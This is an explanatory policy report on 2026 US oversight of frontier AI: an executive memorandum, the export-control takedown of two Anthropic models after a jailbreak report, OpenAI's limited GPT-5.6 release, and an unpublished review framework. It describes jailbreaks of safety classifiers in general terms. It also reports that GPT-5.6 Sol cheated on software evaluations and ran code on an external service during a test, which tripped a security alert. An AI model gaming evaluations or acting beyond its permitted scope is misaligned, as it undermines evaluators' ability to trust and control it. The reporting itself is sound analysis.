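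Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on the AI that military and intelligence agencies use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs these agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. They must also ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

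The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a "supply-chain risk" in February after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Declining a pre-release review would not by itself breach the memorandum, which does not mention the voluntary framework. But a developer that sells to the Pentagon now had to deal with the NSA, which both designates its models and helps write the test methods for national security AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements.

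### How lawyers and policy analysts read the order

Law firms advised AI companies to take the voluntary framework seriously. Skadden suggested allowing for a 30-day access period in release schedules and obtaining security clearances for staff. It noted that the order has no penalties for staying out, but thought that doing so might put a company at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray expects a framework with broad participation to become a de facto standard of care. A company that skipped the review might then have to explain why it had been less careful than its competitors.

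Others thought the administration was preparing a licensing system. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the section disclaiming licensing also provides the basis for a mandatory system. Once a test, a threshold and a designating official exist, a later government would mainly have to make participation compulsory, which would probably require a statute. Sacks acknowledged the danger of "bureaucratic mission creep" but did not believe Trump would allow a licensing regime.

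Other critics said the order did too little. CSIS doubted that it would change how companies dealt with the government, since five major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. The law firm Jones Walker compared the order to a regulator without "the ability to say no". The firm took the cut in the window from 90 days to 30 as evidence that officials saw the window as harmful to competitiveness rather than as a safeguard.

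Thirty days is enough for some useful testing, since CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and the order's benchmark covers only hacking. But it is much too short for patching software. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to the software's maintainers and publishing the details. Most patching would therefore have to happen while only the trusted partners have the model, and the order sets no minimum length for that period.

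The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if a major developer stayed out, but it said broad participation would make federal systems a target for attackers, because they would hold sensitive details about many models. Companies might also face more probing questions about how they had built and trained their models.

Ferren expected the leading American developers to take part anyway, if only to avoid stricter rules. Anthropic said on the day of the signing that it would work with the White House to carry out the order. DeBlanc-Knowles was less confident and could easily imagine a developer rushing a model to market rather than waiting for a federal process.

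## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

### The takedown, June 9 to 12

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of the partners already using Mythos Preview to secure their software.

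Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so a jailbreak that gets past them may unlock only routine work. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks, is more serious. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

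Officials knew the launch was coming. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic notified the government several times and the government did not object. Anthropic says it had explicit approval. An administration official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The June order gave officials no formal way to approve or refuse a launch, which left room for such disagreements.

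Anthropic and the government had also clashed over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) recounts, partly from reporting by *The Washington Post*, that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and added about 50 more after officials had approved the list. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company named in news reports denied any such ties. Anthropic cut off the company's access, but the White House says it had already threatened export controls by then. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

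Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* instead says that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

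On Friday morning Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross and other senior officials met to discuss the model. Officials then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw it. At 1 p.m., an Anthropic source says, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other companies' models could do the same things. Officials were not persuaded, and one later called export controls a "last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

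At Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by phone that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei called back after realizing that the company would have to take the models offline to comply, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to a U.S. official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Both models were offline worldwide by about 10 p.m.

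### How an export license came to apply to a chatbot

American export controls cover software and "technology" as well as physical goods. Technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as the design of an advanced chip. A company that emails the design from Texas to an engineer in Taiwan has exported it. If the company shows the design to a Taiwanese engineer who works in Texas, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to Taiwan. The deemed-export rule does not apply to U.S. citizens or permanent residents.

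Most license requirements come from published rules, but Lutnick imposed this one by sending Anthropic a private "is informed" letter, which he signed himself. The letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the models to any foreign destination or foreign person, as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes that the government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

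Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces under that act, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

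The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American. A Canadian student in Ohio logs in the same way as an American classmate, and an IP address can at best show a user's location, not their citizenship. The requirement took effect immediately, and Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports. Anthropic therefore switched the models off for everyone. The order also applied to the company's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that this could shut out some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem.

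Lutnick's remark to Amodei suggests that officials intended the worldwide shutdown, and that limiting foreign access was a way to achieve it under a law that covers only exports.

### What the jailbreak showed

The letter gave no specific security reason, but officials explained the order in interviews and on social media. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Fears about Chinese access reportedly also played a part (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

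Anthropic replied that Amazon had found very little. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same task, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

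Anthropic's description changed. On June 12 it said the technique "essentially" consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws, and it mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It mentioned the exploit code in its June 30 account. The comparison with other models does cover that code, but Anthropic ran that test in its own defense. Rasser noted in late July that the technical details were still unclear, as was whether any third party had confirmed Amazon's claims.

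Even if Anthropic is right about the flaws, officials may have been worried that a better way around Fable 5's filters might unlock the full abilities of Mythos. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find the same bugs, because it has nothing as dangerous behind its filters. But this reasoning would rule out any release of a model this strong, since nobody knows how to make safeguards that cannot fail. Anthropic said that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop all new releases by frontier developers.

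The quarrel over foreign partners is a more likely reason than the jailbreak for the order to cover Mythos 5. The jailbreak explains little because that model had fewer safeguards to begin with, and Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully.

It is unclear how much testing the government did before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). A U.S. official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention. The letter came only about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. CAISI and its British partner, by comparison, needed a week for their narrow test of Kimi K3. Government testers already knew Fable 5 from before its launch, but they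 could have had only hours to examine Amazon's technique.

### Nineteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Officials had scheduled meetings with the Commerce Department, the CIA and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to press accounts, the government wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which security experts consider impossible for any current model. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had ended without a result by Tuesday.

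In the more technical discussions that followed, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, went through the model's behavior in detail with government specialists. Commerce's teams led the discussions, and the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the NSA and Treasury's chief information officer also took part. The U.S. official told Axios that Anthropic believed it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes, but CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate and asked for more.

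The fix was a new classifier aimed at the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This can be consistent with the official's account, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that testers want closed. But if CAISI thought so well of the original safeguards, it is harder to see why the gap warranted a worldwide withdrawal.

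On June 26, Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed off the market. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

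Sources differ on how long the episode lasted. The license requirement was in place for 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, which is the figure Rasser uses. Public users had to wait until July 1, or about 19 days. Axios gives 20 days, which matches a count that includes both June 12 and July 1.

The June 30 letter mentions three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane, which quotes the letter in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says the detailed terms remain undisclosed. It found no criteria for a new restriction and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

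Anthropic announced more specific promises the same day. It will give government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own staff on hand during the tests. It will also share new jailbreaks and its responses to them, set aside computing power for government testing, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Much of this resembles the review in the June executive order, which any developer may decline. Anthropic's position differs from its competitors', however, because it made its promises to an official who had just shut down its best models and could do so again.

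Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

If Anthropic's account is correct, the technique in Amazon's report would score very low on the first of these, since weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on the last, because asking a model to find and fix bugs takes no special knowledge. With a scale of this kind, the two sides could have argued about something more definite than whether the threat was serious, though Lutnick would still have had to decide what to do on June 12.

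### Whether the law allowed it

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Rozenshtein had considered what the government might be trying to control, which greatly affects how well the law fits.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign employees with access to them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
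| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain them | The letter named the models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

A control on model weights is the easiest to defend, because a foreign engineer who handles the weights has received the technology itself. President Biden's administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that put some weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

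The argument about answers is that Fable 5 might "export" controlled technology in a chat. If the regulations control tools for cyberattacks, they could also control the instructions someone needs to build one. This avoids having to claim that a user receives the model. But it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they did. Mayer Brown adds that the letter does not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop, produce or use.

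Lutnick's letter took the broadest approach by restricting the models as a whole. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable 5 user sees neither. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS told companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not have that power now. The bill is weak evidence of what an older law means, since only one chamber has passed it, but the advisory opinions are stronger because they give BIS's own reading of its rules.

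Commerce could answer that a model differs from ordinary software because of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review doubts that the argument would succeed. With enough effort, an engineer can also work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

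The military-intelligence rule concerns a small group of countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreign person in the world. The firm accepts that models this good at hacking could plausibly help a hostile intelligence service. The government could argue that a server cannot distinguish a Chinese intelligence officer from other foreign users, but that would be a reason to demand better identity checks. Anthropic says it was already blocking adversary countries.

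The order's procedure is also disputed. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2) sets out for identifying emerging technologies. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, also asks for the technical evaluations behind the decision and whether comparable models had faced the same test. Kessler said in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not need one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary license applications, so BIS needed less agreement to cut off every foreign user than it normally seeks for a single export license.

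The order had a reasonable legal basis for covering weights and the foreign employees who handle them, but a weak one for covering ordinary users, who were nearly everyone it affected. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also saw a possible free-speech problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

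### Why no court ruled

Anthropic could have applied for a license, but the letter contained no standard for it to meet. It could also have sued, but such a case is harder than most challenges to an agency because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on court review. A challenger would have to argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead. A lawsuit would have taken time while its best products stayed offline, and it might have antagonized the officials who could allow them back online.

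The first to sue was a customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada. On June 23, it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the models were informational materials, which sanctions law protects. A week later the order was no longer in effect, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane.

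The government can therefore still use the legal theory. Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS could restrict the models of developers that ignore the June executive order, S&P Global reports. The order expressly does not authorize licensing, and its procedure is voluntary, but Kessler was describing a penalty for developers that stay out of it. The next developer to get such a letter would also have to choose between negotiating for a few weeks and suing for longer, so the legal question may not reach a judge then either. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports.

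### The Pentagon dispute and the question of motive

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration for months before the June order. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and in February the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which the government had never before done to an American business. The label barred the military from using Anthropic's models and contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

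Anthropic challenged the label in court, and a federal judge concluded that it was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The litigation was still pending when Lutnick's letter arrived. The Pentagon had used a procurement power, which affected only what the military and its suppliers could use, while the Commerce Department's export-control order deprived every customer of two products.

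Some officials' statements make it easy to believe the order was retaliation. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Another official told Axios, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if no perfect technical fix existed, a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough, although that would not make a dangerous model safer. The order also singled out one company, without a published standard that could have applied to others.

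Spencer Fane also finds it significant that Lutnick addressed the final letter to Brown rather than Amodei. That is weak evidence, since Brown had been doing much of the technical negotiating.

Other facts better support the view that the order was a security measure. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had no obvious reason to hurt the company. Bessent and Wiles, who took part in Friday's meeting, had been repairing relations with Anthropic since the spring. CAISI and the NSA spent the following weeks on technical details, and the government lifted the order once Anthropic had made changes. Officials who mainly wanted to damage the company could have kept it waiting much longer. Two weeks after the takedown, OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request, although it had no comparable feud with the administration. Sacks and the White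 House deny that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

Officials probably believed that the models were dangerous, and their distrust of Anthropic probably made the response harsher. When the company said the jailbreak was minor, they took this as a refusal to take the matter seriously, and they went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. The Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but it thinks this administration's record of punishing opponents leaves little reason to trust its motives. Lutnick gave no findings about the jailbreak that would have let outsiders check the security case, so they have to judge it largely by what they already think of the people involved.

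## The limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's two best models were still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release a model with similar hacking abilities. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had planned an open launch for June 26, 2026. The government requested a limited release but never issued an order. OpenAI agreed and gave all three versions to about 20 organizations, and everyone else had to wait until July 9.

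### What officials asked for

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners while the administration worked out how to test such models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview in April, but by its own choice.

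OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the limited preview on Wednesday, June 24, The Information reported. He also spoke with Commerce Secretary Lutnick that day. Axios' source says Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* describes a blunter call in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without the agencies' approval. Both versions rest on unnamed sources, but in both Lutnick wanted agencies to approve the model. Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier.

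A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because it was taking a heavier hand in general. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials also wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

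Test results partly support the comparison with Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) rates Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test that CAISI also uses. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Sol, which completed the institute's 32-step simulated break-in seven times in ten. GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Mythos Preview three times in the spring, though the test conditions may have changed since then. However, the security company Irregular judged Sol's hacking ability to be about equal to or slightly better than that of GPT-5.5, which was already available to the public.

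OpenAI's own rules did not require a limited launch. The company rated Sol "High" for hacking, one level below "Critical". A model is rated "Critical" if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and built parts of exploits but did not produce a complete attack on its own.

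### How the government vetted customers

According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said in a June 26 briefing that the company had sent the government a list of names and received feedback on it. They said they couldn't share details of how the White House was approving customers. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the first group had 20 partners and that one way they could get access was through Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock. OpenAI kept the models out of ChatGPT during the preview.

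OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in public than in private. Its announcement mentions partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that the company only told officials who they were. But Altman had written to staff the day before that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". His memo is probably closer to the truth, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own employees, and executives also described officials responding to names in their briefing.

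The published accounts don't mention any customer that officials turned down, so it is hard to tell whether they screened the list closely or mostly accepted OpenAI's choices. The government also did not publish criteria that a hospital or security company could have used to argue for being included.

OpenAI expected to add customers the following week, including some foreign ones. By July 8 it was expanding the preview globally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Sending customers' names first helped it avoid a quarrel like Anthropic's over the foreign partners Anthropic added to its Mythos list. On the day OpenAI's preview began, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations return to Mythos 5. Officials were therefore deciding who could use the best models of two competitors, through an export license requirement for Anthropic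 and a request to OpenAI.

The arrangement resembled the selection of "trusted partners" in the June order, but the order has no provision for delaying a public release. OpenAI's executives said at the briefing that no voluntary framework existed yet.

### Thirteen days of testing

CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a July 9 interview transcribed by CNBC (2026), Altman said that when the testers found a problem, OpenAI either fixed it or argued that the behavior was desirable. He said the company made "many changes" and that the government's technical ability had impressed him. He expected the same officials to review OpenAI's next model soon, which gave him good reason to speak politely about them.

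Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that Altman did not give details of the changes. One may be the stricter safeguards described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published on launch day. OpenAI says that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those of earlier models, which also hinders some legitimate users. But OpenAI had already advertised its strongest safeguards yet on June 26, before the preview testing. It had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much safer the government's review made the model.

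The system card's chapter on hacking ability includes outside tests by Irregular and the British institute, but no section on CAISI's work. The GPT-5.5 card had one. The public therefore learned less about CAISI's hacking tests of GPT-5.6, which officials had restricted, than about its tests of GPT-5.5. CAISI may have kept its findings private because they would help attackers, but it could still have said which risks it tested and whether OpenAI fixed the problems it found.

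The card also describes signs of malfunction rather than misuse. METR, a group that measures what AI models can do on their own, caught Sol cheating so often on software tasks that it did not consider its main measurement reliable. During one impossible task set by the British institute, the model ran code on an external service and set off a security alert. The reasons officials gave for the limited release, however, were about hacking.

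On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Late that night, the company announced that all three versions would come out on July 9. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) attributes the clearance to the Commerce Department, and OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Smillie. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

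The preview lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had told his staff to expect. The testing evidently revealed nothing that took much longer to fix.

### Who decided on the release

The White House official was right about the law, since no statute or regulation required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI gave up a planned launch, submitted its customers for approval, and opened the model to everyone after the government agreed. The table compares the June order with what happened.

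| Function | Under the June order | In the GPT-5.6 case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The NSA director, with a classified benchmark due by August 1 | Officials treated the model as "Mythos-like" before the deadline for the benchmark |
| Testing | No specific agency | CAISI, with OpenAI's experts on hand |
| Deciding on release | The developer | Officials, who approved the first customers and cleared the broad launch |
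| Enforcing the decision | No one | No formal penalty, though Lutnick had just used export controls against Anthropic |

The order did not give the release decision to any of the officials involved. The National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the Commerce Secretary are only consulted in the review. Altman also named Treasury Secretary Bessent among the people OpenAI worked with, but Treasury helps design the procedure and does not decide which models may go on sale.

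OpenAI could legally have refused the informal request and launched on June 26, whereas Lutnick's letter to Anthropic carried civil and criminal penalties. But an informal request is harder to challenge in court. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the Anthropic order, could point to a signed letter and the law it cited. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June would probably have had trouble identifying a government decision for a court to review, since officials could say that OpenAI had chosen its own customers.

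### Why OpenAI complied

The action against Anthropic is the most obvious explanation for why OpenAI accepted a limited preview. OpenAI said it did so because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That reasoning makes most sense if OpenAI thought an open launch might lead to a longer delay or a forced withdrawal. Lutnick didn't need to mention export controls for Altman to know he could use them. The Center for American Progress regards the Anthropic order as an implicit threat to every later frontier model. Tom's Hardware reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, compared the threat to a "Sword of Damocles" and predicted that companies would slow their releases.

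The timing is not conclusive. A source told Axios that OpenAI began working with officials on the release before Anthropic took its models down. OpenAI had given CAISI access to its models for almost two years, so early cooperation on testing would have been normal, but accepting limits on who could buy the model was new. Knowing when officials first asked for those limits would help explain why OpenAI accepted them. If OpenAI agreed to them before June 12, the Anthropic order cannot have been the reason. If it was still preparing an open launch after that date and changed its plans following Lutnick's call, the threat is a much better explanation.

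Government contracts gave OpenAI another reason to stay on good terms with officials. It was one of seven companies with agreements for the Pentagon to use their AI, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, and it had seen what Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to. Reports also said that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake in the company. Altman said the reports had many inaccuracies and that government ownership had nothing to do with how AI should be regulated. But the accounts of the June talks don't mention contracts, so this explanation has less direct support. It would be stronger if records showed that officials raised OpenAI's federal business, and weaker if a developer with hardly any government customers agreed to a similar request just as readily.

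In its announcement, OpenAI also gave a reason of its own for a "phased release", saying that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. The company had already offered GPT-5.5 Cyber only to selected users in the spring. But Altman called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news" in a post on X, and a person familiar with OpenAI's thinking told WIRED that the company was not happy about it. Caution may explain why OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and welcomed more testing, but it doesn't explain why the company dropped an open launch that it considered safe enough. Evidence that OpenAI had planned a restricted release before the government's request would change this assessment.

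The request was also fairly easy for OpenAI to accept. The company expected to wait only about two weeks, and for the first few days of the preview its main rival's best public model was offline. OpenAI was helping the administration develop the framework and wanted a process it could use for later models, so a public fight would have reduced its influence. It might have answered differently if officials had asked for a six-month wait or rejected its largest customers.

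Fear of export controls was probably the main reason OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to certain customers, while its existing relationship with CAISI and its own safety concerns made the testing easy to accept. Altman's later remarks don't settle what OpenAI's motives were. Asked about the voluntary review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, he told Axios, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He said closer work with safety institutes becomes more important as models improve, but by then he also knew what had happened to Anthropic.

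A refusal would show more clearly whether these requests are voluntary. If a developer turned down a similar request and officials responded with export controls, other companies would know that the request had effectively been an order. If the developer launched on schedule and kept its models and contracts, the White House's claim that companies decide for themselves would be much easier to believe.

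## The unpublished framework of August 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before the agencies had finished the procedure that the June order called for. On August 3, a White House official announced that this procedure, the August framework, had been finished by the August 1 deadline. The official would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials met with company staff the next day and told them the White House would not publish the text, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

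Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended those meetings or heard about them. The government has since added a little in court. On October 30, it gave the nonprofit Protect Democracy an index of records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes one of them as a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31. The date supports the official's claim that the agencies finished on time. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on the day of the company meeting that it was still unclear whether the text was final.

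### Who has read it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. The August 4 meeting also included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

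Officials did not let participating companies scan or photograph the document, so the companies have to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A company's lawyers may therefore have no text to consult when they disagree about what the company promised.

The White House has not published its criteria for deciding which companies to invite. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, which could explain why officials did not brief them. But a developer approaching the frontier needs to know the rules before its next model crosses the threshold.

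Foreign governments are in a similar position. The European Union declined to comment on the framework and Britain did not respond to questions, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Conner's October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. This matters for Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested several American models before release.

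### What it contains

The main account of the terms is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which draws on several people briefed on the August 4 meetings. The table separates their account from what the June order and government records establish.

| Subject | June order and government records | Unnamed sources | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Models above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risks" mean |
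| Review steps | The developer may ask whether a model is covered and give access for up to 30 days | Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release | How a developer starts a review, and whether officials can extend it |
| Testing body | None named | Officials from several offices | Who runs the tests and who settles disagreements |
| Confidentiality | Rules on secrecy, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage and detailed access logs | Who receives the results |
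| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together; officials send developers the names they have cleared | No account of how officials choose | The criteria |
| Bad result | No consequence | No account of one | Whether the developer has to wait, fix the model or limit its customers |

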